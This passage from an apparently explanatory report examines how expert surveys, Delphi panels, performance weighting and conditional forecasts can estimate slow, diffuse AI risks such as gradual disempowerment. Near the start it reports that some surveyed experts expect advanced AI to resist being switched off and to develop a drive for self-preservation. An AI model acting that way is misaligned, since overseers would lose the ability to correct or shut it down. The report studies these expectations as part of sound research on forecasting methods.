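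Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

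Respondents who knew less about AI safety were more likely to hold the tool view. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

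Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which explains only about 5 percent of the variation. The causation could also be reversed, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three of which warned of danger from advanced technology, and none clearly changed respondents' views. Briefing a skeptical panel is therefore unlikely to remove the disagreement, although reading a few pages is a weak test of what longer study would do.

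Field's two camps also disagree about whether AI can be controlled, but gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on that, because even perfectly obedient software could replace workers. One respondent complained that people overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". A panel with equal numbers from both camps might still contain nobody who has studied such harms.

### Panels of political scientists

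Bright Line Watch's panel provides unusually good evidence on how well political scientists forecast. Little, in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, checked its forecasts of 69 events that would clearly have been bad for US democracy. The panel gave these events an average probability of 45 percent, and 22 percent of them happened. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate. Respondents from outside the main subfields of political science did only slightly better than someone who always says 50 percent, and so did the quarter of respondents with the lowest opinion of US democracy.

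Little then took the median answer for each event, which reduced the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.17. Correcting the median for the panel's past pessimism reduced it to 0.10. Little reports no test of the correction on new events, so the 0.10 figure may be too favorable. Even so, the result suggests that correcting a shared bias can help more than averaging, because averaging only cancels errors in different directions.

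Forecasts can reveal such a bias because they can be checked against outcomes. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, searched 19 waves of the same group's surveys for signs of bias in experts' ratings of democracy and found none. But nobody knows the correct rating of a democracy, so they could not check the ratings directly. Ratings of human influence have the same problem.

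Bright Line Watch's July 2026 survey did not ask about AI's effects on democracy. Its report mentions AI only because three AI forecasting systems answered some of the same questions. Another standing poll, of international relations scholars in the United States, covered the Iran War in March 2026 (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, *Snap Poll 24 Report*, 2026). The introduction to the 2026 report of the American Political Science Association's task force on AI lists democracy, public administration, the labor market and public opinion among its topics, which could supply questions for the existing panels. Bright Line Watch has also added specialists before. For *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025), it surveyed 40 online misinformation experts alongside 520 political scientists.

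In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), 54 international disinformation experts rated the political threat from video deepfakes highest, at an average of 6.31 out of 7. *On the same page?* covers almost a hundred academics, fact checkers and journalists in Europe, who broadly agreed that AI-generated disinformation poses risks for democracy. The 6.31 rating doesn't measure how fast or how far trust in elections will fall. The people in the European survey work on countering disinformation, and a researcher who considered the threat trivial would probably have chosen another subject.

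### Who agrees to answer

The same problem affects any panel that people choose to join. Murphy and colleagues list 4,013 potential respondents in four expert groups, and 280 of them (7 percent) completed at least one survey. The rate was 3.5 percent in industry and 11 percent in policy. Field's response rate was about 10 percent, and a survey of economists on AI and growth invited 4,866 experts and kept 121.

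A low response rate is a problem only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, as when people with a particular view of the topic are more interested in it. In Murphy and colleagues' first survey, 28 percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14 percent of the experts on the team's original list. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18 percent of the list but only 8 percent of respondents.

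Murphy and colleagues corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. If effective altruism were the only concern, each respondent with such ties would count as 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 of a person and each of the others as 86 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.2. Raking makes this adjustment for one characteristic after another and repeats the cycle until the weighted panel resembles the target on all of them. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring, but raking works only if the company staff who answered hold the same views as their colleagues who didn't. The people with the most relevant knowledge may also be bound by confidentiality, or have a financial interest in what the public believes about AI.

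Raking also reproduces any skew in its target group. In this case, 60 percent of that group lived in North America and 77 percent were men. Such a panel may be adequate for questions about US work hours, but it is a poor basis for judging how AI will change wages in India or politics in Nigeria. A larger panel, such as the 272 experts in a Delphi study of AI risks, reduces random noise but does not correct this kind of skew.

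Letting people nominate themselves or their friends can make a panel worse. Murphy and colleagues accepted recommendations from the experts they had invited and sent 172 further invitations as a result, but they set minimum qualifications for those who enrolled this way. Anonymity can also rule out reweighting, as it does for Bright Line Watch, which protects its experts by collecting no demographic data.

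### Cooke's classical model

The makeup of a panel affects how much weight each group's opinions get. Murphy and colleagues had 119 policy experts and 68 economists, so a simple average would have given the policy experts almost twice as much influence as the economists. They therefore gave each of their four groups equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting individuals by performance instead. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes his method, in which experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The researcher knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) suggests using about ten seed questions.

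For each question, an expert gives 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* questions, the researcher counts how often the true value fell into each interval and writes the proportions as *s*. The gap between the two is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*),

where an interval that caught no true values adds nothing. The **calibration score** *C* is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2 × *N* × *I*. In plain terms, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

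An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so Cooke added an **information score**. The researcher sets a plausible range for each question, wide enough to include every expert's answers, and calculates what share *rᵢ* of that range each of the expert's intervals covers. The score for one question is

*K* = Σ *pᵢ* × ln(*pᵢ* ÷ *rᵢ*),

and the researcher averages it over the questions. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 10, 30 and 60 score 0.41, and quantiles of 25, 30 and 35 score 1.77. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the researcher measures the shares on a logarithmic scale.)

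The **weight** is *C* × *K*, or zero if *C* is below a chosen cutoff. The researcher scales the weights so they add up to 1. The table shows three invented experts after ten seed questions. It uses a cutoff of 0.05 and average information scores equal to the two just calculated.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
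| Anna, wide ranges | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 61% |
| Ben, narrow ranges | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 39% |
| Carl, narrow ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.77 | 0.003 | 0% |

All three experts claimed that 90 percent of true values would fall between their outer quantiles. Nine out of ten did for Anna, six for Ben and four for Carl. Ben's poor calibration lowers his weight, but his narrow ranges make up for much of that loss. Carl missed only two more questions than Ben, but his calibration score is less than a fiftieth of Ben's and he gets no weight.

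### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on the seed questions. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33, but that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them.

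A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but much more informative. Performance weighting scored higher on the product of calibration and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that, for one panel on the spread of invasive fish in Lake Erie, performance weighting had a smaller advantage on questions not used to set the weights, but still outperformed equal weighting.

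These results justify trying the method, with some reservations. Whether performance weighting does better depends on accepting Cooke's formula for trading calibration against information. A decision-maker who fears overconfidence more than vagueness could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke also helped run many of the tests. With only about ten questions, luck can determine who stays on the panel, as Carl's case shows. All these tests measure whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. They can't show that it predicts performance on the question the researcher cares about, which may concern a much more distant future.

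### Why good seed questions are hard to find

For an invasive fish, researchers can test experts on measurements from similar lakes. For AI's effect on society in 2050, the obvious test questions are about next year's figures for labor's share of income, voter turnout or the proportion of firms that use AI. An economist could do very well on these by assuming that next year will look much like this one. That assumption would fail if AI broke the historical pattern, so weighting experts by their scores could give the most weight to the people least likely to foresee the change.

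Questions about past technologies can cover longer periods. A researcher could ask how electrification changed factory wages, but any economic historians on the panel may already know the answer, and the other panelists would be guessing about history.

The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. But the answers to questions about AI adoption, chip sales, electricity use and programming jobs all depend on how fast AI advances. An expert who misjudges that speed may get them all wrong for that one reason, and the formula will count each error separately.

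It is also unclear which field the questions should come from. Questions about benchmarks would favor computer scientists and questions about wages would favor economists, so whoever writes the questions influences whose view of 2050 prevails. Splitting the causal chain reduces this problem because each group can have seed questions about its own part.

Murphy and colleagues plan a looser version of Cooke's idea. They ask the same people about near and distant dates, to check later whether the most accurate short-run forecasters expect a different long run from the others. The scored forecasts by Tetlock and colleagues offer some support, since specialists who did better over five years kept their advantage over 25 years, but only on nuclear proliferation.

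### Averaging quantiles or averaging distributions

Even with equal weights, a researcher can combine two forecasts in two very different ways. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast labor's share of income in 2050. Anna's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 45%, 50% and 55%, and Ben's are 25%, 30% and 35%. Both forecasts are bell-shaped.

Averaging the quantiles gives 35, 40 and 45. Averaging the distributions means averaging Anna's and Ben's probabilities for each possible outcome.

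| | Anna | Ben | Average of quantiles | Average of distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 45 | 25 | 35 | 26 |
| 50% quantile | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 95% quantile | 55 | 35 | 45 | 54 |
| Chance of 35 to 45 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of less than 35 | almost 0 | 95% | 5% | 48% |

Averaging the quantiles produces a narrow forecast centered on about 40 percent, which both experts consider almost impossible. Averaging the distributions produces a curve with two humps, one around each expert's median. The two combined forecasts have the same median, so a report that gave only the median would hide the difference.

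The averaged quantiles are so narrow because the distance between them is the average of the distances between each expert's own quantiles. The gap between Anna and Ben never enters the calculation. In terms of probability densities, if *f* and *g* are the heights of their curves at the same quantile, the height of the combined curve at the averaged quantile is

*h* = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ *f* + 1 ÷ *g*),

which is the harmonic mean of the two heights.

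Averaging quantiles makes sense when experts agree on how the world works and differ only by small errors of judgement. If ten economists use the same model but read its inputs slightly differently, averaging their distributions would make the group look less certain than any of its members. For slow AI risks, experts more often disagree about the mechanism. If Anna believes that new jobs will replace the old ones, as they have before, and Ben believes that AI will do the new jobs too, a compromise estimate of 40 percent reflects neither view.

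The work-hours forecasts by Murphy and colleagues show a milder version of this gap, since averaging the experts' distributions gave a wider range than a typical expert did. The wider range better summarizes what the panel as a whole thinks possible. For a diffuse risk, the researcher should also publish each expert's distribution, so that readers can see whether one group of experts accounts for the worrying end of the range.

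## Do repeated rounds improve judgement or produce false consensus?

Anna and Ben, whose forecasts of labor's share in 2050 were twenty points apart, might move closer if they read each other's reasons. Experts in a Delphi study can do this, and their answers usually converge. In most of the RAND experiments that Dalkey describes, a wide spread in the first round narrowed in each later round. But convergence improves a panel's accuracy only if the answers also move toward the truth. Agreement is a false consensus when it comes from the procedure or the choice of panel rather than from shared evidence.

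### How feedback could help

The case for feedback depends on people having some idea of how much they know. If they do, experts with good evidence will keep their answers when the group disagrees, and those who were guessing will change theirs. Over several rounds, the informed members should pull the group toward the truth.

Suppose seven experts forecast labor's share of US income in 2050, and the true figure turns out to be 40 percent. They first answer 36, 44, 48, 52, 56, 60 and 68, so the mean and the median are both 52. The three lowest have studied automation closely and keep their answers. The three highest were guessing, and each moves halfway to the median, to 54, 56 and 60. The mean falls to 50, which is closer to the true figure, but the median is still 52.

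The median doesn't change when people move toward it without crossing it, because the same expert stays in the middle. It can improve only if someone crosses it, and a statistic alone gives nobody a reason to do that, though an argument might. If the three informed experts explain their figures and persuade the two at 52 and 56 to come down to 46 and 47, the median drops to 47. Whether experts see reasons or only numbers therefore matters a great deal when a method reports medians.

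### How a panel can agree on a wrong answer

Now suppose none of the seven knows more than the others, and in each new round everyone moves toward the median by a quarter of their original distance from it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 36, 44, 48, 52, 56, 60, 68 | 40, 46, 49, 52, 55, 58, 64 | 44, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 60 |
| Interquartile range | 16 points | 12 points | 8 points |
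| Error of the median | 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Average squared error of the experts | 240 | 198 | 168 |
| Variance of the answers | 96 | 54 | 24 |

The interquartile range halves, but the median is as wrong as before. A reader who sees only the third round will think the panel knows much more than it does. The true value is inside the range of answers in the first round, but below all of them by the third.

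In each column, the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their answers is 144, the square of the group's 12-point error. This relationship always holds for a group's mean, which here equals the median. Experts can therefore become more accurate on average while the group's answer doesn't, so evidence that individual answers improved over the rounds isn't enough to show that the panel's answer did.

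Anchoring can produce this pattern even if nobody learns anything. People move towards the median because they have just been shown it, and because they know that the researchers will publish something like it as the best estimate. Sackman complains that a Delphi in effect gives the panel the "correct" answer after the first round. Each expert's earlier answer is also an anchor, and may keep them from revising it enough after they hear a good argument for a large change.

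Sackman compares Delphi to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in the 1930s. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far it moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three who could hear one another. The groups' estimates soon settled around a common figure, although the light had not moved. The comparison is a little unfair to Delphi, since Sherif's subjects had no information to share and experts usually have some. It fits best where experts know least, as may be the case when they forecast human influence over politics in 2050.

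Fatigue adds to the pressure. Sackman argues that by the third or fourth round, even stubborn members give in to spare everyone another questionnaire. He also doubts that panelists think hard about their answers. As a participant in a Bell Canada study, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each.

Estimates can also converge because dissenters leave. If the experts at 36 and 44 drop out after the first round and the others keep their estimates, the interquartile range falls from 16 points to 8, the same narrowing as in the table, and the median rises to 56, further from the truth. Bardecki's 1984 study of Delphi participants found that people with more extreme views were more likely to drop out, though it was not a fully controlled experiment. Hsu and Sandford (2007) warn in *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process* that losing members between rounds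 can jeopardize a study's validity, because panels are small and qualified replacements are scarce. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

### Does Delphi beat other methods?

Helmer called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based mostly on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to replies in 1975. But neither side had much evidence. Sackman found only a few experiments that compared Delphi with face-to-face groups. Dalkey's Delphi groups did slightly better on almanac questions, but the difference could have been due to chance. Farquhar's did substantially worse at estimating a complex software project. Campbell's Delphi groups forecast 16 economic indicators better than his discussion groups did, but the discussion groups had no leaders and had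 to follow a fixed timetable, which Sackman thought had severely hampered them.

Delphi studies multiplied much faster than tests of the method. Hader (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, cites an estimate of about 1,500 studies by 1979 and still calls the evaluation of the method incomplete. Woudenberg's 1991 review of quantitative applications, as harsh as Sackman's, found no evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and attributed the consensus mainly to pressure to conform to the group statistic.

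The most favorable summary is by Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), who counted how often Delphi groups were more accurate than the alternatives:

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups, which pool individual answers without any exchange | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Their tally of studies suggests that some exchange between participants is better than none, and that structured exchange is better than an open meeting. But it gives small and large studies the same weight and does not account for the size of each difference. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea. Many experiments used students who answered factual questions and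 saw only a median or a mean, while RAND's early panels had specialists exchange arguments over weeks or months. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that validation studies are few and often don't report the conditions a reader would need to interpret them.

Only a few experiments have separated the effect of reasons from that of statistics. According to Sackman, Dalkey found in 1969 that showing people the group median produced as much consensus as showing them the median with arguments. Sackman took this to mean that the arguments had little effect. But in an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received statistics, and only the changes in the reasons group tended to be improvements. If this holds generally, convergence is a poor measure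 of how well the feedback works.

### Two experiments on social influence

Researchers outside the Delphi tradition have tested the numbers-only version more rigorously. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich, who sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12. Each group answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. On two questions the students learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after every round, and on two they saw everybody's answers. They earned money for any estimate within 40 percent of the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

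Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many estimates lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, which can be at most six in a group of 12. Feedback lowered this number by about one. In the example with seven experts, it falls from one in the first round to zero in the third. The students also became more confident in their answers.

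This resembles a Delphi in which no reasons are shared, except that Lorenz and colleagues showed the mean instead of the usual median. A few huge guesses can inflate a mean. Across all first estimates of the number of murders, the mean was 838 and the median 170, while the true number was 198. Students shown such a mean saw a figure far above most answers and above the truth. Since most of them had guessed too low, it sometimes pulled them in the right direction by accident. Farrell's reanalysis of the data also found that individual students became more accurate on average, as they must when the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same.

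Six years later, *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reported that exchange can also improve the group's answer. In decentralized networks, where everyone had about the same influence, group estimates reliably became more accurate even as people's answers grew more alike. In centralized networks, where a few people had most of the influence, the group's error became more likely to grow. The decentralized groups improved because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less, which is the mechanism Delphi's supporters had assumed.

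The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because no student in Zurich had a privileged position either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed data on 2,885 people from four experiments, including these two, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the first answers as well as on who influences whom. When a few people made extremely high guesses, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because this kept those guesses from dominating the average. When the first answers were spread more evenly around their center, equal influence worked better. In the mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the group's initial diversity and accuracy similarly determine whether influence helps.

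Forecasts of labor's share can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how much wild guesses can distort the results, so showing all panel members the same summary is probably sensible. Answers to a question about the number of AI agents in 2040, however, could differ by a factor of a million. In both cases, the researchers would also want to know how accurate the first answers were, but they can't find that out for a forecast of 2050.

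If exchange helps, most of the benefit may come early. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an estimation game in which people in groups of six guessed a proportion three times. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second. These are individual errors, so the group answer may have improved less. The result gives little support to a fourth or fifth round that provides only updated statistics.

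### What counts as consensus

Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, note that researchers use the consensus of a hand-picked panel as a form of evidence, so the definition of consensus matters. Some studies require a minimum percentage of the panel to choose the same answer or group of answers, while others set a maximum interquartile range.

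Either rule can hide a split. For example, 20 experts might rate the threat AI poses to voters' influence from 1 to 7, with 16 choosing 5 and four choosing 1. The interquartile range would be zero, so the panel would pass any test based on it, even though a fifth of its members see almost no threat.

Whether a panel reaches consensus under a percentage rule depends on the cutoff and on who is still answering. If eight of 12 experts rate the threat at 5 or more, the 67 percent agreement meets a 60 percent rule but not a 75 percent rule. If two of the four dissenters then leave, agreement rises to 80 percent and the panel meets the stricter rule as well, although nobody has changed their mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. Two departures would hardly matter in a panel that large, but a general tendency for dissenters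 to leave would still matter.

Researchers should publish their cutoff for consensus before the first round, because if they choose it after seeing the answers, they can find consensus on almost anything. They should also avoid the rule "continue until the panel agrees", because it lets the study end only when the dissenters have given in or dropped out.

### Keeping disagreement visible

The simplest protection against false consensus is to collect and publish independent first answers. Sackman noticed that most Delphi reports left out the spread of first-round answers. In one study of cashless payments, first-round estimates of the average transaction ranged from one cent to 100 dollars. If a report shows both the first and last rounds, readers can see how much of the agreement existed before anyone saw the group's view.

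The second round can show the panel's reasons before its numbers, or without them. This gives experts an argument to evaluate, such as that firms will still need people to take legal responsibility, instead of only a median. But the organizers choose and shorten the arguments, and Sackman thought this let them steer a panel to any conclusion they liked. Publishing the full set of reasons and including arguments from both ends of the range would help.

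Stability is a better test than agreement for deciding when to stop running rounds. The researcher compares the distributions of answers in two successive rounds and calculates what share of the panel would have to change their answers to turn one into the other. Answers are commonly considered stable if that share is below 15 percent. If ten experts say 30 percent and ten say 50 percent in both rounds, their views are stable, and the study should report both groups and their reasons. Stability doesn't show that anyone is right, since the experts may just be tired of the question.

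Experts' resistance to the group can also be informative. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* observes that social influence can lead a group to apparent agreement on a value far from the truth, and proposes accounting for how individual members respond to it. If better-informed people move less, the estimates of those who hold firm deserve more weight. However, when nobody can check the answer, those who hold firm might just be stubborn rather than better informed.

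Murray Turoff, who edited the handbook *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* with Harold Linstone, went further and gave up consensus as a goal. Around 1970 he devised the policy Delphi, a method for drawing out the strongest opposing views on a policy question. Panelists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and how much they trust it. The organizers then follow up the items on which the panel splits. They may find that two experts oppose a tax on automation for different reasons, one thinking it unfair and the other unenforceable. For gradual disempowerment, a policy Delphi could be more useful than a median date, because people disagree about whether a loss of influence would be bad as well as whether it will happen.

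The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman helped to develop, produces a group estimate without pressing experts to agree. Experts first research the question and answer alone, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss what the question means and what evidence they have. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second answer, and the researchers average these. In SHELF, by contrast, the group settles on one probability curve. Open discussion again exposes experts to forceful speakers, whose influence Delphi's anonymity was supposed to prevent, so the private second answer and a good facilitator are essential.

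### AI forecasters who did not converge

In AI forecasting, the best-known attempts to bring opposing groups together produced very little agreement, genuine or false. The larger was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Longterm Wiki reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts took part between June and October. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers offered prizes for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

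After four months of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3 percent, about eight times as much. The two groups' views had hardly converged. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's research director, says the team wanted to record both groups' starting points, and concedes that the groups "might both be wrong". Later results on AI benchmarks favored the experts, according to Longterm Wiki, but short-run benchmark questions can't show whose extinction forecast is right.

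One possible explanation was that the two sides had not engaged with each other deeply enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants, who were all domain experts, gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Because the researchers picked people for their disagreement, these figures don't measure how common either view is.

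The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. Neither side moved substantially toward the other during the project. Resolving even one of the best cruxes would close only about one point of the roughly twenty-point gap on average, by the participants' own estimates. So the evidence of the next few years may not bring the two sides together either.

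Each side had a reason to keep its estimate. The skeptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are of much use in forecasting. If they are right, failing to refute such an argument is no reason to abandon a low estimate based on how rarely such disasters happen. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on these arguments. In their view, the historical record is little help in judging an unprecedented technology, and the skeptics' low estimates come more from a rule about evidence than from any rebuttal. Another round of Delphi feedback would not resolve this disagreement. The argument for gradual disempowerment also has many steps, from cheaper machine labor to weaker voters, so a mixed panel on that subject would probably split the same way.

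Academics who enter adversarial collaborations seem to be somewhat more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in one. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers classed as complicated. But these researchers could usually run an experiment to test their rival theories, which isn't possible for forecasts about AI in 2100.

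Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement on a broader question. The skeptics gave a median 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covers a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes than the one about 2100, so it is hard to tell which difference brought the groups closer. A panel asked only about sudden catastrophe before 2100 would not have revealed this agreement.

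## What can forecasts conditional on an AI scenario tell us?

Two experts who disagree about AI's effect on society may expect AI to advance at different speeds, or they may expect the same AI to have different effects. An unconditional forecast combines these beliefs because it takes account of every scenario the expert thinks possible. Researchers can separate them by asking for the probability of each scenario and for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true.

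### Splitting one forecast into two beliefs

Suppose that AI progress will be either slow, moderate or rapid. An expert gives each scenario *s* a probability *pₛ* and expects a mean outcome of *mₛ* if it comes true. Her unconditional mean then has to be

*M* = Σ *pₛ* × *mₛ*.

Here are two invented experts who forecast labor's share of US income in 2050:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional mean |
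|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: probability of scenario | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Dana: labor's share | 56% | 52% | 32% | 52% |
| Erik: probability of scenario | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| Erik: labor's share | 54% | 53% | 50% | 52% |

Their unconditional forecasts are identical, but if both became certain of rapid progress, Dana would lower hers by 20 points and Erik would lower his by only two. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups questions of this kind. They found that experts disagreed mainly about the effects of highly capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive.

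Researchers can also use the formula to check whether an expert's answers are coherent. Suppose a third expert gives the scenarios probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent and expects labor's share to be 58, 54 and 40 percent. Her unconditional mean should be 52.4. If she answers 38, she has made a mistake, because no set of probabilities could produce a mean below her forecasts for all three scenarios. To justify an answer of 47, she would have to raise the probability of rapid progress from 20 to about 55 percent. The researcher can show her the mismatch and ask which answer she wants to change. She may have forgotten about rapid progress when she answered the unconditional question.

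The sum works for means and for the probability of an event, but not for medians, which panels often use. If an expert is 90 percent sure of a scenario in which labor's share is close to 54 percent, her unconditional median will be close to 54 percent whether she expects 32 or 5 percent in the other scenario. An unconditional median still can't lie outside the range of the conditional ones, so the simpler test applies to medians too. The sum doesn't work for group medians either, because the expert who gives the middle answer to one question may give an extreme answer to another.

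### What experts expected from slow and rapid progress

Between May and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel conditional questions in two surveys, wave 9 on risks and wave 10 on benefits. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines results from wave 9 with those in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

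| Median expert's forecast | Latest figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |

The experts expected cybercrime losses to more than double even if AI progress is slow, an increase about half as large as the one they forecast for rapid progress. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI favors attackers, who can use deepfakes and personalized messages, while defenders have to deal with old systems and human error.

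The question on authoritarianism comes closest to gradual disempowerment. In its yearly Democracy Index, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. In the unconditional forecast, the median expert expected that number to stay roughly the same through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance of at least four and a 5 percent chance of at least five. The Forecasting Research Institute interprets a total of four as two of today's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian. Experts who expected higher numbers argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought that rapid progress would widen the range of political outcomes, mostly toward less democracy.

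This count is a crude indicator of a diffuse risk. The index has two categories between full democracy and authoritarian rule, so voters in several countries could lose much of their influence before the count changed.

Some forecasters expected the gains in life expectancy to go mainly to people with higher incomes, while optimists thought that AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could afford. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years just by catching up. Many doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term against tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths from these diseases high.

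Forecasters also expected rich countries to benefit more. With rapid progress, the median expert forecast was for growth of 5 percent a year in advanced economies in 2050, more than double the recent trend, and close to 6 percent in developing economies, about what they achieved in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that workers in poorer ones would lose their traditional route into more productive jobs. Growth rates alone would not show this slow loss of economic influence.

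Forecasters expected little change in global life satisfaction in either scenario. The average score on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the score much. Some expected the owners of AI to keep most of the new wealth, or feared a "crisis in human purpose". Judging by the reasons the Forecasting Research Institute reports, some forecasters were predicting how people's lives would go, while others were predicting how a statistic that rarely changes much would behave. If the score hardly changed during a pandemic, it may not change during a gradual loss of human influence either.

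Another question in wave 10 may be more useful for studying dependence on AI. The median expert estimated that US chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress was rapid. Respondents warned that a minority of heavy users dominates this average, so a rise could mean that a few people depend on AI completely while most could still do without it.

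### How likely is the rapid scenario?

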